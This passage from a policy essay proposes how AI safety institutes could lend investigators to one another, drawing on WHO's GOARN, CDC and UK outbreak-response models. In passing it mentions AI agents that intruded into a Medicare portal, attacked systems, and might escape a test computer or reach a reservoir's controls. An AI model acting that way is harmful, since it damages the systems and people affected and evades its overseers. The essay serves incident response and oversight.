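Under this arrangement, Australia's AI institute would have heard of the Medicare breach in mid-August, instead of nine days after an email in September. Australia might still not have borrowed anyone, since its signals intelligence agency could help with the forensic work. But the agency running the portal could have closed the weakness a month earlier, and a country whose own agencies couldn't do the forensic work would have had time to ask for people who could.

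## Finding the right experts: open call, roster or standing team

Once a state has asked for help, WHO has to find people to send. GOARN puts out an open call to its partner institutions each time, rather than keeping a list of experts who have promised to go. Some governments and humanitarian organisations prefer a roster, a list of named experts checked in advance and available on call. Others pay for a standing team, whose members have no other post to leave. Both take more work before an emergency than an open call does, but make it more likely that somebody will be free.

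### How GOARN fills a role

Suppose a health ministry needs a French-speaking laboratory scientist for six weeks. The request for assistance goes to all focal points, according to *GOARN* (2023), an entry in WHO's policy manual. A focal point at, say, a public health institute in Lyon asks around the laboratories, finds a willing scientist, gets her manager's agreement and submits an offer with her CV and dates.

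The Operational Support Team screens the offers and drops candidates who lack an essential requirement, such as speaking the required language. WHO's technical leads, the specialists in charge of each part of the response, then judge whether the remaining candidates' experience fits the job. The WHO country office where the candidate would work makes the final decision.

Some partners are themselves associations, which pass the call on to their members. ACIPC, the Australasian professional body for infection control, forwarded one GOARN request to its members and asked each volunteer for a CV, a range of dates, the longest possible stay and the positions they would take. Only members could apply through ACIPC, and only complete applications that met every essential requirement would be considered.

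An open call lets WHO look for skills that nobody thought to list in advance. The 2018 call for Équateur included social anthropology, and a roster drawn up by epidemiologists might well have contained no French-speaking anthropologist. An open call also reaches far more people than WHO could interview and keep track of.

Another advantage of taking offers through institutions is that the employer has normally agreed to release its scientist before WHO spends time on her. Someone who volunteers independently may find out later that her manager won't let her go. The institution's nomination also serves as a reference, although a focal point may be tempted to nominate whoever is easiest to spare.

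The disadvantage is that WHO can't know how many offers will come, or whether any will fit, because each partner decides afresh every time. *Perspectives on deployment of humanitarian workers through operational partnerships* quotes interviews about staff WHO borrowed for the Rohingya refugee crisis in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. They came through GOARN and through standby partners, humanitarian organisations that lend staff from their own rosters. One interviewee called these deployments a "life-saver", another wanted them to be "more timely and reliable", and a third complained that Western institutions supplied a disproportionate share of the people.

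Someone else proposed a roster of people who had already done good work in Cox's Bazar, so that WHO could ask them back. We can't tell from these single remarks how many people agreed. But the last one points to a gap, since an open call doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to remember who was good.

### How many partners can actually send someone

*Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (Parry, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey sent in July 2022 to the focal points of all 85 partners in WHO's South-East Asia and Western Pacific regions. Of the 47 institutions that answered, 21 (45 per cent) had deployed someone through GOARN since joining, and 19 (40 per cent) described themselves as ready to deploy immediately.

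Fourteen of the 47 (30 per cent) had no arrangement for freeing staff. Eighteen kept paying people while they were away and 17 gave them leave, but only nine brought in somebody to do their work. An epidemiologist who leaves for six weeks without cover comes back to a backlog, and her colleagues may be less keen on the next request.

The 45 per cent is probably too high for the partners as a whole, because an institution that takes part in missions has more reason to fill in a questionnaire than one that joined years ago and has done nothing since. The true share would be 25 per cent (21 out of 85) if none of the 38 partners that didn't respond had ever deployed anyone, and 69 per cent if all of them had. The lower half of that range seems more likely. By the same reasoning, the share ready to deploy at once could be as low as 22 per cent.

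Response rates also differed by region, with 17 of 22 partners answering in South-East Asia and 30 of 63 in the Western Pacific. The survey went by email to the people who receive requests for assistance, and nearly half of them didn't reply within three weeks. People are more likely to ignore a questionnaire than a request for help in an epidemic, so this is limited evidence of how they would respond to a real outbreak. It does suggest that some of these contacts aren't paying much attention.

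Many partners that did answer were unsure whether they could deploy. Among the 29 with expertise in surveillance and risk assessment, 16 said they could, two said they couldn't, and 11 didn't know. Among laboratories, 11 could, six couldn't, and ten were unsure. An institution that has never worked out whether it can release a microbiologist has to start working that out when the request arrives. The obstacles that partners named were mostly ordinary: slow internal approval, contracts, money, routine work, family commitments and missions that lasted too long.

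Thirty-five of the 47 partners gave training as a motive for joining, 34 gave contact with other partners, and 30 gave taking part in international deployments. Membership numbers are therefore a poor measure of how many people GOARN can send. The AI institutes should expect the same, because an institute may join a pool to learn from larger ones and have nobody to lend.

Parry and colleagues found two changes that might bring more offers. Partners suggested pairing less experienced staff with people who had been on missions before, and 31 of the 47 (66 per cent) were interested in remote deployment, in which the expert helps from home. The survey didn't test whether that interest would lead to offers, but remote work would remove several of the obstacles at once. In an AI incident, much of the evidence consists of files that an evaluator could examine from another country if the owner allowed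 it.

### The CDC roster

The US CDC chose a roster after struggling to keep sending staff to West Africa over 21 months of Ebola. Deployments usually lasted about 30 days, so local officials had to keep getting to know new arrivals, but longer deployments would have harmed the programmes that CDC staff ran at home.

In June 2015 the CDC set up a Global Rapid Response Team, which Stehling-Ariza, Lefevre and colleagues (2017) describe in *Establishment of CDC Global Rapid Response Team to Ensure Global Health Security*. The team combined 18 full-time responders, who could stay in the field for up to six months, with a roster of more than 400 staff from across the agency. Roster members kept their regular jobs and were on call for two months a year. They avoided months when they were needed in those jobs, and the organisers spread skills, languages and experience evenly across the year. Supervisors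 agreed in advance to absences during the on-call months.

This addresses the uncertainty that Parry and colleagues found among GOARN's partners. The employer still has to consent, but it does so once, without time pressure, and for a limited period. However, the roster has to be larger. If each person is on duty for two months a year, an agency needs six people on the roster for each one on call. A roster of 400 would have about 67 people on call in any month, which fits CDC's statement that at least 50 were always available.

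From September 2015 to December 2016, the team sent people on 291 assignments totalling 10,148 person-days, an average of 35 days each. That average is close to GOARN's, but much of the work was done in the United States. The Zika response took up 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of that work took place in CDC's own operations centre in Atlanta. By June 2017 the totals had passed 420 assignments and 14,000 person-days, according to *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners' Contributions* (2017).

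The 2016 yellow fever outbreak in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was a harder test. CDC's specialists in mosquito-borne diseases would normally have led the response, but they were busy with Zika. The team sent 22 of its own members, and the specialists advised them from headquarters. CDC had chosen the 400 people on its list the year before with languages in mind, but the team still ran short of Portuguese speakers for Angola and sent some fluent Spanish speakers instead.

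Stehling-Ariza and colleagues worked for CDC and present the team as a model for other countries. They don't compare its deployments with what the agency could have sent without it, so the figures show that people on the roster went, but not how many would have gone anyway. The yellow fever arrangement may be their most useful evidence for an AI pool, because it shows that a few scarce specialists who can't travel can still direct a larger number of competent people who can.

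### The British standing team

Britain responded to the same epidemic by setting up a standing team instead. In June 2015 its prime minister announced the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team, a partnership between the government's public health agency and a group of universities led by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Its core members are employed to respond to outbreaks, and they also do research and train people abroad. Raftery, Hossain and Palmer (2021) explain in *An innovative and integrated model for global outbreak response and research* that employing a core team avoided the cost and complication of replacing specialists taken from their day jobs in the health service.

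The team took a year and a half to establish and three years to become fully operational, and in the meantime WHO declared Zika an international emergency. Raftery and colleagues base their account on the team's documents and 19 interviews, mostly with people close to the team. They worked at or with the London School, so their enthusiasm for the model calls for some caution, but their reports of delays are more credible because they favour the project.

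Most of the team's deployments have gone through GOARN. Carmichael's *GOARN Deployments* lists 12 of them between April 2017 and June 2020, involving 56 staff. Seven of the 12 involved three people. The team sent far more, 26 over a series of deployments, to the Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it also managed the group that analysed the epidemic's data. In 2018 it sent three people in response to the request for Équateur.

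A partner institution can host a standing team that answers the open call. CDC sent specialists through GOARN and also ran its own missions. WHO gets a dependable source of offers without paying for it, and the government that pays for the team can keep it at home or send it elsewhere.

The British list also includes a mission that mainly saved effort. In June 2020 two people went to Tajikistan to assess its capacity for diagnosing COVID-19, and they advised against sending a microbiology laboratory. An AI pool should count such visits as successes. A small institute that thinks it needs six evaluators may need only one person for two days to establish that an agent has done nothing unusual.

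In 2022, Britain added a separate team for outbreaks at home, which works alongside the international one (Olufon, Bray and colleagues, 2026, *UKHSA Field Services Rapid Investigation Team*). Few AI institutes could afford even one such team. If serious incidents that need foreign help turn out to be rare, its members would spend most of the year waiting unless they also did research, as the British team does. AI institutes already employ researchers, so making some of them available would be cheaper than hiring others to stand by.

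### Medical teams that WHO checks in advance

To treat patients, WHO uses a separate system of Emergency Medical Teams, complete units that bring their own staff and equipment. Nearly 300 medical teams went to Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. They saved many lives, but later evaluations found that many of the teams had lacked the preparation and skills they needed, as *Organizational structures, coordination, and financing mechanisms among governmental emergency medical teams* (2026) recounts. WHO published minimum standards in 2013 and revised them in 2021. Teams now have to go through eight steps for WHO to classify them for international work.

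The standards classify teams by what they can do. *Development and Implementation of the World Health Organization Emergency Medical Teams* (2018) describes the smallest type, a mobile clinic that must be able to see more than 50 outpatients a day and stay at least two weeks. WHO and other teams check each applicant against the standard for its type, and countries can then choose from a directory. The check covers the whole unit, including its response time and equipment, whereas GOARN's technical leads review individual CVs.

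Advance checking seems to help with speed. After a cyclone hit Vanuatu in 2015, the first team arrived from Australia within two days, and 20 teams had helped by the time WHO published its *Public health round-up*. The WHO official in charge credited the new mechanism, but Australia is a near neighbour and might have been as quick without it. These units can be large. *Turning the World Health Organization Emergency Medical Team Experiences Into Actionable Standards* (Stewart, 2026) discusses a French field hospital that went to the island of Mayotte after a cyclone in December 2024. About 90 staff worked there in rotation for 37 days and carried out 268 procedures on 205 patients.

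AI incidents are unlikely to need units of 90 people, but the principle could still be useful on a small scale. Three or four evaluators who bring their own secure computers and have worked through old logs together would be more useful on the first day than four highly qualified strangers. However, nobody has yet agreed what such a unit should be able to do. WHO could set a standard of 50 outpatients a day because medicine had long experience of running clinics. The AI institutes would have to start with a modest standard, such as reconstructing an agent's actions from a set of practice logs within two days, and revise it as they learned.

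### The skills an AI pool would need

GOARN has a written competency model with separate profiles for team members and team leaders, and partners can build training around it. An AI pool would need a similar model, and five skills seem essential to include.

| Skill | Work in an incident | Where such people are likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | reproduce the behaviour on a test system and measure how often it occurs | AI institutes, non-profit evaluators, developers |
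| Cyber forensics | reconstruct from logs and servers what the system did, and check whether it still has access | national cybersecurity agencies, private security firms |
| Biosecurity | judge whether a model's output would really help somebody make a dangerous pathogen | public health agencies, defence laboratories, universities |
| Interpretability | study the model's internal computations to find out why it acted as it did | developers, universities, some AI institutes |
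| Incident command | set priorities, divide up the work, arrange shifts and keep one agreed record of the facts | emergency services, cybersecurity agencies, armed forces |

An institute would want evaluation and forensics experts in almost every serious incident, because without them it can't say what happened or whether it will happen again. Fewer incidents call for biosecurity experts, but others can't easily fill in for them, because an AI evaluator usually can't tell whether a page of plausible laboratory instructions is worthless or alarming. Interpretability specialists can do little without access to the model's internal workings, so there is no point in sending one until the developer has agreed to give that access.

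AI institutes are mainly research organisations, so incident command is the skill they are most likely to overlook. It is also the hardest to lend to another country. An interviewee from Cox's Bazar thought borrowed staff should have specific technical tasks and leave management to people who would be there longer. A visiting incident commander would also have to give orders to civil servants in an unfamiliar government. The affected country should supply the person in charge, and the pool could offer an experienced adviser to assist.

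The list leaves out language skills, which CDC found it couldn't assume experts would have. Much AI work happens in English, but a hospital's staff may write their incident notes and describe what they remember in Korean or Swahili. Experience with a particular developer's systems would also be valuable, because each company keeps its logs differently.

### A roster for common skills, an open call for rare ones

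A network of ten AI institutes is too small to rely on open calls the way GOARN does. If one in ten institutes could spare a suitable evaluator, a request would bring only one offer.

A roster fits a small network better. Suppose the institutes wanted five people on call at all times: two evaluators, two forensic specialists and an adviser on incident command. Under CDC's rule of two months a year, they would need 30 people, an average of three from each member. The largest institute could supply more than three and the smallest perhaps one. Even one person is a substantial commitment for an institute of 15, but a predictable one, and its director could keep that person at home during the months when a major test was due.

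CDC could do this because it was a single employer and could hold a supervisor to an absence he had approved. Ten governments would have to rely on each other's promises, and any of them might break one if an incident at home took priority. A roster would also go out of date faster in AI than in epidemiology. Someone expert in testing last year's models may not know how to run this year's agents, so members would have to retest people regularly, perhaps with the practice logs they used for admission. WHO reclassifies its medical teams for a similar purpose, as Casey, Cosico and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Emergency medical team reclassification in WHO's Western Pacific Region*.

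For rare skills, the open call is still the better method. It wouldn't be worthwhile to keep a specialist in the safety of water-treatment software on call all year in case an AI agent got into a reservoir's controls. The coordinator could instead describe the problem and ask for volunteers, provided it had more than ten institutes to ask. The open call also suits biosecurity and interpretability, at least at first. If the few people with these skills can't leave their posts, they could advise the roster's evaluators remotely, as CDC's yellow fever experts did with the responders in Angola.

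Using a roster still requires choosing among candidates. One Cox's Bazar interviewee recommended a call with each candidate before accepting them, even those from a roster. Half an hour of conversation is a small effort compared with several weeks of working with the wrong expert. The affected country should also have the right to turn a candidate down, as WHO's country office does.

### Who may join, and who has an interest

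GOARN admits only non-commercial bodies. WHO's list of partners in May 2020 included Aix-Marseille University, the charity Amref Health Africa and Britain's Animal and Plant Health Agency. The rule keeps out firms that might use a mission to sell tests or drugs, and it excludes relatively few outbreak specialists because most work for public or charitable institutions.

The same rule would deprive an AI pool of far more expertise. Many of the people who best understand advanced models work for the companies that build them, and much of the skill in cyber forensics is in private security firms. Emergency Medical Teams are a precedent for a less strict rule. Casey and colleagues note that private companies can host them, as can governments, charities, universities and armed forces. But medical teams treat patients, and others can see fairly soon whether they do so competently. An AI investigator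 may have to decide whether a company was at fault, and an error in the company's favour could go unnoticed for years.

Universities are the easiest to admit. They would add biologists, interpretability researchers and computer scientists, and they aren't necessarily less dependable than government bodies. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, seven of 16 universities said they could deploy, compared with eight of 15 government organisations. The numbers are small, some institutions fell into more than one category, and all of them rated themselves, but the results show no sign of a large difference.

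Non-profit evaluators should also be able to join, since testing models is their main work. Each candidate's independence needs checking case by case. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for early access to models, which a critical report could put at risk. University researchers can have industry grants or consulting contracts. Institute staff may own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it.

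Banning every expert with ties to AI developers would leave a very small pool. It would be better to require disclosure for each incident, at the stage when GOARN's experts submit their CVs and available dates. Each expert would list her recent employers, shareholdings, research funding and job applications, and any access the developer involved gives her institution. Some ties, above all current pay or shares, should disqualify her from that incident. The affected country would see the rest before accepting her. Background checks are a separate matter, because a person can be trustworthy with secrets and still have a reason to go easy on a company.

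Governments also have interests. An evaluator from the American institute might find it awkward to conclude that an American developer had withheld evidence, but might also be the only candidate whose government could obtain the logs. A country could reasonably accept her for the technical work and ask someone from a third country to write the findings. With ten members, this will sometimes be impossible, which is another reason to admit universities and non-profits.

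Private security firms fit better as contractors than as members. A state that needs 20 forensic analysts for a month can hire them. The pool could keep a directory of firms that have passed a common test, much as WHO does for medical teams. The firm would report to the state as its client, and the state should not hire a firm that also works for the developer.

Investigators need the developer's own engineers, who know what the log entries mean and which safeguards were switched off. These engineers should answer questions and help run tests, but people from outside the company should choose the tests and write the conclusions. Engineers from a rival developer would know almost as much and have no reason to protect the company, but they could use its logs to benefit their own employer. A rival could still contribute general tools or computing power, or explain a common type of failure, without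 seeing confidential material from the case.

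## Getting experts to work: contracts, pay, vetting and speed

An expert whom WHO has selected needs a contract, a medical check, security training and often a visa before she can travel. Several of these steps can run at the same time, so the slowest largely determines when she starts work. Nobody seems to have published reliable figures on how long GOARN takes to deploy people. An AI evaluator might not need a flight or a visa, but she would need permission to see a company's logs, which could take longer to get than either.

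### A contract worth one dollar

GOARN experts work for WHO on a short-term consultant contract with a nominal value of one US dollar. Under WHO's *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018), the expert's home institution, a GOARN partner, continues to pay her salary and benefits and maintains her health and accident insurance. WHO pays for an economy-class air ticket and a daily allowance for hotel, food and local transport.

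The one-dollar contract brings the expert under WHO's insurance and the UN's security system. Under it, she reports mainly to the WHO office in the country, follows WHO's rules above her employer's, and may publish scientific papers about the mission only after WHO has cleared them. Her final report goes to WHO, and the health ministry and other GOARN partners can usually read it.

The expert's employer still monitors her during the mission. Carmichael, who managed deployments for the British standing team, told its members to check in with the team every day, to send it their own situation reports as well as WHO's, and to get a director's approval before agreeing to a new task or location. These rules protect staff from drifting into work they didn't agree to, but they also mean that the lending institution receives information throughout the mission. That is rarely a problem with case counts,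 but an AI developer might object strongly if the information concerned its unreleased model.

WHO's *Entitlements for non-staff on emergency deployment* describes other terms on which WHO borrows people. Standby partners usually pay and insure their own people, and WHO has no contract with the individual. In a variant called a reimbursable loan, WHO refunds the partner's costs, including the salary, and adds a 7 per cent management fee. AI institutes could use both models, because a large institute can afford to lend an evaluator free of charge, while one with fifteen staff may agree only if somebody pays for a replacement.

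WHO's insurance for experts is limited. It pays up to $50,000 for an accident or emergency illness, including at most $10,000 for medical evacuation. An air ambulance between continents can cost many times that. WHO treats its policy as an addition to the expert's own insurance, so a focal point needs to check before the mission whether the employer's policy covers the rest. If an accident kills the expert, her family would receive about $516,000, based on the February 2022 salary scale. The policy also covers war and terrorism but excludes nuclear, chemical and biological risks, so on a plain reading it might not cover an expert harmed by a deliberately released pathogen she was investigating.

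WHO lists third-party liability insurance for standby personnel but not for GOARN experts. An epidemiologist advising a ministry probably faces few such claims, because the ministry decides whether to accept the advice. The gap would matter much more for someone running forensic software on a hospital's computers.

### From selection to the first day of work

Once WHO has approved an expert, it assigns her a contact in its personnel department, who takes her through the remaining steps.

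| Step | Who has to act | Can it be ready before an outbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical check | the expert and her own doctor | mostly, if she keeps it up to date |
| Training in security and in WHO's procedures | the expert, online | yes |
| Code of conduct | the expert and her institution | yes |
| Contract | WHO and the expert | the supporting papers, yes; the contract itself, no |
| Visa | the host country | rarely |
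| Security clearance for travel | the UN's security department | no, but it depends on training that can be |
| Flight and hotel | WHO | no |
| Briefing | WHO's regional and country offices | only in general terms |

Outside experts who advise WHO normally also declare their financial interests, and they can fill in that form early too and update it later.

Some steps must happen in order. WHO won't issue the contract before the medical check, and the UN won't clear an expert to travel until she has finished its two security courses. Carmichael warned her colleagues not to travel until their contracts were in place. But an expert can take the courses while waiting for a doctor's appointment, and apply for a visa in the same week.

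An invented example shows why the order of steps matters. Suppose the medical check takes four days, the contract two, the visa twelve and the journey two. Done one after another, they take 20 days. If the expert applies for the visa on the first day and completes the medical check and contract while she waits, the whole process takes 14. Issuing the contract faster would then save nothing, because she'd still be waiting for the visa. Removing the visa requirement would save six days. A coordinator who wants faster deployments therefore has to find out which step is holding people up, which may not be the one with the most forms.

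Visas are a likely cause of delay, since neither WHO nor the lending institution controls them. *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Salmon, Brinkwirth and colleagues, 2024) lists slow visa issuance and uncertainty about the criteria among the things that held experts up. It recommends using more people from the same region as the outbreak, partly because travel is shorter and visa rules are often easier.

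WHO's internal hierarchy also causes delays. One person interviewed for *Perspectives on deployment of humanitarian workers through operational partnerships*, the study of Cox's Bazar, said that administrative questions sometimes passed through three or four offices, from the field up to Geneva, before anyone answered them.

WHO has found a few ways to save time. A returning consultant can avoid repeating the medical check by signing WHO's *Undertaking by Consultants*, which certifies that she has had no illness since her last medical clearance and is fit for a similar assignment. WHO can still order tests if the statement proves false. Carmichael also pointed out that experts can prepare much of the paperwork in advance. A standing team can do this routinely, but a university scientist who volunteers once in ten years probably has nothing ready.

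Experts can arrive before they have the accounts they need for their work. *Themes and subthemes identified from interviews with example quotes*, a table from the Cox's Bazar study, includes a complaint from someone who got an official email account only halfway through the deployment. Some colleagues were using their personal email in the meantime. Using personal email is a nuisance in a refugee camp, but it would be a serious security failure when investigating a company's confidential logs.

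### How long experts stay, and how long they take to arrive

Mobilisation time runs from the request to the expert's first day of work, and deployment length runs from that day until the expert leaves. Most published figures are for deployment length. WHO described the usual length as four to six weeks in its 2018 terms and as four to eight weeks in its 2023 policy manual. In the Western Pacific records that Salmon and Effler analysed, the median was 27 days, just under four weeks, and half of all missions lasted between 16 and 42 days.

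Experts stayed somewhat longer in Cox's Bazar, where 43 GOARN deployments lasted 40 days on average and 22 standby deployments lasted 119. Several people interviewed there thought GOARN's missions were too short. One wanted a minimum of three months, and another said that recruiting someone takes as much effort for a short stay as for a long one. Two weeks of preparation, for example, would equal about half the length of a 27-day mission but only an eighth of a 119-day one. Longer missions would make better use of that effort, but fewer employers could spare anyone for them, and Salmon and colleagues found during COVID-19 that longer stays make it harder for the most experienced people to take part.

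An AI mission might last only two or three days if the question is narrow, such as whether an agent still has access to a server. Two weeks of preparation would be far too long for such a mission, so shorter missions need more of their paperwork done in advance.

The evidence on mobilisation time is much poorer. The study of Cox's Bazar reports conflicting opinions on speed but no measurements. Salmon and Effler had the dates on which GOARN activated each operation and the dates of individual deployments. They published how long missions lasted but not the time between activation and deployment, which would in any case include time spent waiting for a request. The most useful measure would be the time from each request to the first day of the expert who filled it, and perhaps somebody at WHO could compile this from the database they used.

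Individual cases show only roughly how quickly experts deployed. Carmichael says the British team deployed to Équateur in May 2018, the same month as WHO's preliminary call. If the three experts left by the end of May, they did so less than three weeks after that call. But some of the team's members had no other job to leave and knew WHO's forms well, so other partners may well have been slower.

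The claim that GOARN teams arrive within 24 hours needs particular caution. WHO's *Rapidly detecting and responding to health emergencies* says that WHO deploys field teams and activates its response networks within 48 hours of an emergency. It gives no data with that statement on how often WHO succeeds, and the field teams could be staff who are already in the country. Activating GOARN also only starts the search for experts.

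Other 24-hour figures are well documented, and people may have mixed them up. One is the treaty deadline for states to notify WHO. Another comes from WHO's emergency fund, which can release money within 24 to 72 hours of the start of a crisis, according to the WHO Foundation's *Prepare, Predict, Act*. That money can pay for an expert's ticket, but the expert still needs a visa and an employer's permission to go, which a laboratory may be reluctant to give its only virologist.

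Other organisations have measured the full delay between an alert and a response. *Identifying transferable lessons from cholera epidemic responses by Médecins Sans Frontières* reports a median delay of 22.5 days for the charity's responses from 2015 to 2018, with delays of up to 31 days in Malawi, 78 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 126 in Mozambique. It cites two other reviews of outbreaks that found delays of 10 and 55 days. These figures include the time needed to confirm the disease and decide to act, so they don't measure how quickly GOARN completes an expert's paperwork, but they do show that a response within a day or two would be unusual.

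Faster deployment may justify all this preparation. A member of the British team told Raftery and colleagues that a small team does the most good by going very early, because later arrivals join a huge WHO operation and have little influence on its direction. The same argument is plausible for AI, because the first investigators decide which logs to preserve and which systems to leave untouched, and later ones may be unable to recover what has been lost.

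For every mission, starting with the first, an AI pool should record when the request went out, when the affected country accepted an expert, when she received access to the evidence and when she began to examine it. Without a record of when she received access, the pool could count a deployment as fast because the evaluator arrived within a day, even if she then waited a week for a password.

### Abuse by responders

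Quick recruitment also carries risks for the people experts come to help. During the 2018–2020 Ebola response in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, women accused aid workers of demanding sex in exchange for jobs, and some accused them of rape. In September 2021, an independent commission appointed by WHO reported that it had identified 83 alleged perpetrators, both Congolese and foreign, at least 21 of whom had worked for WHO.

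These totals don't separate people who came through GOARN from WHO's other staff and contractors, so they don't show whether any GOARN deployees were implicated. Communities have no reason to care about the difference, since they see an expert on a one-dollar contract as a WHO representative.

WHO now screens candidates through ClearCheck, a database that UN organisations use to share the names of former personnel with established or pending allegations of sexual misconduct. Before this, someone dismissed by one agency could apply to another that knew nothing about the dismissal. But the database only includes former personnel whom somebody has reported, so a university scientist on his first mission won't appear in it, even if he has committed misconduct at home. Residents also need a safe way to complain, and supervisors who will act on complaints.

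Experts on loan are harder to discipline because two organisations share the responsibility. WHO can end an expert's contract and send them home, but only the employer can dismiss them from their permanent job. In its terms, GOARN asks the institution to agree that its expert will abide by the code of conduct. An AI pool should also settle in advance who investigates a complaint and when the employer must be told the result.

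AI missions will often involve fewer people and less contact with residents than an Ebola response, but anyone who travels should go through the same screening. The pool would also need to guard against misuse of evidence, such as an investigator copying a developer's code for a future employer or selling details of an unfixed weakness. If the institute that caught him kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, he might join the next mission through another country. To prevent this, members could share substantiated findings of misconduct and give the person concerned a right of appeal.

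### What an AI expert needs instead of a visa

An AI evaluator working from her own office doesn't need a plane ticket, vaccinations or a hotel, but she still needs permission from people outside her institute. The developer's permission may be the hardest to get.

**Security clearance.** Much of the evidence in an AI incident will be commercially confidential rather than classified, and most experts could examine it without a government clearance. But an attack on a power grid, or a model that has given useful advice on a biological weapon, would quickly involve classified material. High-level vetting can take months, and governments don't automatically accept each other's results. The AI institutes' network has ten members, and it's unlikely that all 45 pairs of them already have agreements to recognise each other's clearances.

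The institutes could reduce the problem by keeping as much work as possible unclassified. For the rest, each government could tell the others in advance which clearances it accepts and for what kind of material. A country could then see from the roster, for example, that it can show classified logs to the Canadian evaluator but not to the Kenyan one. This would be awkward between partners, but less awkward than discovering the restriction after the Kenyan evaluator has arrived.

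**Confidentiality.** An expert would normally promise not to reveal the developer's secrets or the affected country's weaknesses. But her own institute may need to know that the same model is attacking systems at home, so the agreement has to allow warnings to other potential victims, without details that would help an attacker. It should also give the developer a few days to ask for trade secrets to be removed from a report, without letting it delete conclusions it dislikes. WHO's right to clear scientific papers is tolerable because WHO didn't cause the outbreak, but a developer with the same right would be editing findings about its own conduct.

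**Liability.** An investigator might crash a hospital's booking system while copying its logs, or lose a laptop that holds confidential files. A model might escape from the computer she is testing it on. Unless governments have already agreed who pays for such damage, their lawyers will want to settle it before anyone starts work. The affected country could pay for honest mistakes made while following its instructions, as it would for its own staff, and the lending government could be liable for recklessness or deliberate harm. Standby partners already insure their people against third-party claims, but ordinary policies may well exclude the loss of a developer's model, which could be worth billions of dollars.

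The investigator also needs written permission to enter the affected systems. In many countries, accessing a computer without authorisation is a crime, even with good intentions. A minister's invitation may not be enough if a private company owns the server.

**Access to the model and the logs.** In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. These agreements provide part of the access an investigation needs, but they were designed for planned testing. Investigators also need the exact version of the model involved, the instructions it had received, the tools it could use, the safeguards that were switched on, and a record of its actions. Testing OpenAI's public models, for example, would have shown little about the Medicare intrusion, because the agent lacked those models' safeguards.

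An agreement between a developer and one institute also doesn't necessarily let the institute share its access with a visiting evaluator from another country. It would be better for developers to accept in advance any investigator who meets agreed conditions on clearance, interests and confidentiality. They could still object to a named individual, but would have to give a reason within, say, 24 hours. OpenAI's same-day briefing of Australian officials suggests that a willing company can move quickly, though a briefing provides far less than access to the company's records.

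**Secure computing.** Logs of this kind may contain passwords, patients' names and working attack methods, so nobody should send them to an evaluator's ordinary laptop. The developer could give outside investigators access to an isolated workspace, but it could then watch them work and see which explanations they are considering. An institute could host the evidence instead, if it has enough computing power and the developer trusts its security. The most sensitive material, such as the model's internal parameters, will probably stay on the developer's premises, so an investigator would have to travel there and may need a visa.

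### What to sign before a crisis

The British and American institutes took a small step towards lending staff in April 2024, when they signed a memorandum agreeing to explore exchanges of personnel. They would still have to settle who would insure an evaluator on loan and who could dismiss her. The next step could be a standard contract like GOARN's one-dollar contract, in which the parties need to fill in little more than the name, the place and the dates.

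| Document | Who signs | What it settles beforehand | What remains for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending agreement | all the institutes or their governments | pay, insurance, liability, discipline, recognition of clearances | the expert's name, task and dates |
| Evidence agreement | each main developer, its home government and the institutes | who may see the model and logs, how soon, and under what protection | the model version and files |
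| Personal file | each roster member and her employer | vetting, training, confidentiality, interests | any new ties to the companies involved |
| Host agreement | each country that may ask for help | legal permission, data protection, accounts | the systems concerned and their owners' consent |

The lending agreement is the easiest to conclude, because the institutes already cooperate and can copy most of the text from GOARN and the standby partners. All ten institutes should sign the same text. Negotiating in pairs would produce 45 agreements, and an investigation by people from four countries would fall under six of them.

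The evidence agreement will be the hardest to reach. Developers have little to gain from it before an incident, and once there is a risk of prosecution, they may break a voluntary promise on their lawyers' advice. Governments could make it a legal duty, but only the developer's home government could easily enforce it. A modest start would be an agreement to preserve all relevant logs from the moment an alert goes out. A company would find it hard to object, since preserving logs reveals nothing, and a later investigation would remain possible while the parties argue about access.

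The personal file needs regular updates because vetting expires and people's jobs change. An evaluator with no ties to a developer in January may be applying to work there in June. Under the on-call arrangement borrowed from the US CDC, she could update her file just before each of her two months on duty. The institute could also test her secure account then, to catch a lapsed password before an emergency.

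The country that most needs help may not belong to the network, and so may not have signed any of these documents. The coordinator should therefore keep a short version of the host agreement, in several languages, that a government can sign within hours. In it, the government would name an official in charge, permit the experts to examine the listed systems, and accept the pool's standard liability terms. Countries don't have to join GOARN to receive its experts, and an AI pool shouldn't require membership either.

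## Investigating together at a distance: SARS and AI incidents

Many people who help with an outbreak never travel to it. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, virologists studied the new disease in their own laboratories while WHO connected them by telephone, video and secure websites. AI investigators may have to travel even though they work mostly with files, which might seem even easier to study remotely. When OpenAI let outsiders investigate an attack by its AI agents in the summer of 2026, they could read the agents' logs only inside the company's San Francisco offices.

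### Finding the cause of SARS

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) emerged in Guangdong Province, in southern China, in late 2002. On 21 February 2003 an infected traveller arrived at a hotel in Hong Kong and passed the disease to 15 other guests, who carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada (Mackenzie and Merianos, *The legacies of SARS*, 2013).

WHO issued a global alert about an unexplained pneumonia on 12 March, when hospital staff in Hong Kong and Vietnam were already falling ill. Three days later, with more than 150 suspected new cases reported, it issued a second alert. This alert named the disease and gave a case definition, a short description that doctors could use to decide whether a patient counted as a case. Hospitals in Toronto and Hanoi could then count cases using the same criteria.

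WHO set up separate networks of virologists, clinicians and epidemiologists, who conferred daily by telephone or video. The virologists looked for the cause and worked on diagnostic tests. The clinicians compared symptoms and treatments in "virtual grand rounds", remote versions of the meetings where hospital doctors discuss difficult cases. The epidemiologists studied how the disease spread.

The laboratory network started on 17 March with 11 laboratories in nine countries, and two more joined later. Within about a week, several of them had found a new coronavirus. Finding it in sick people didn't prove that it had made them sick, and some laboratories had found a different virus in their patients. A Dutch laboratory supplied the proof by infecting monkeys with the coronavirus, which gave them a similar illness. WHO announced on 16 April, 30 days after the network began work, that the new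 virus was the cause of SARS.

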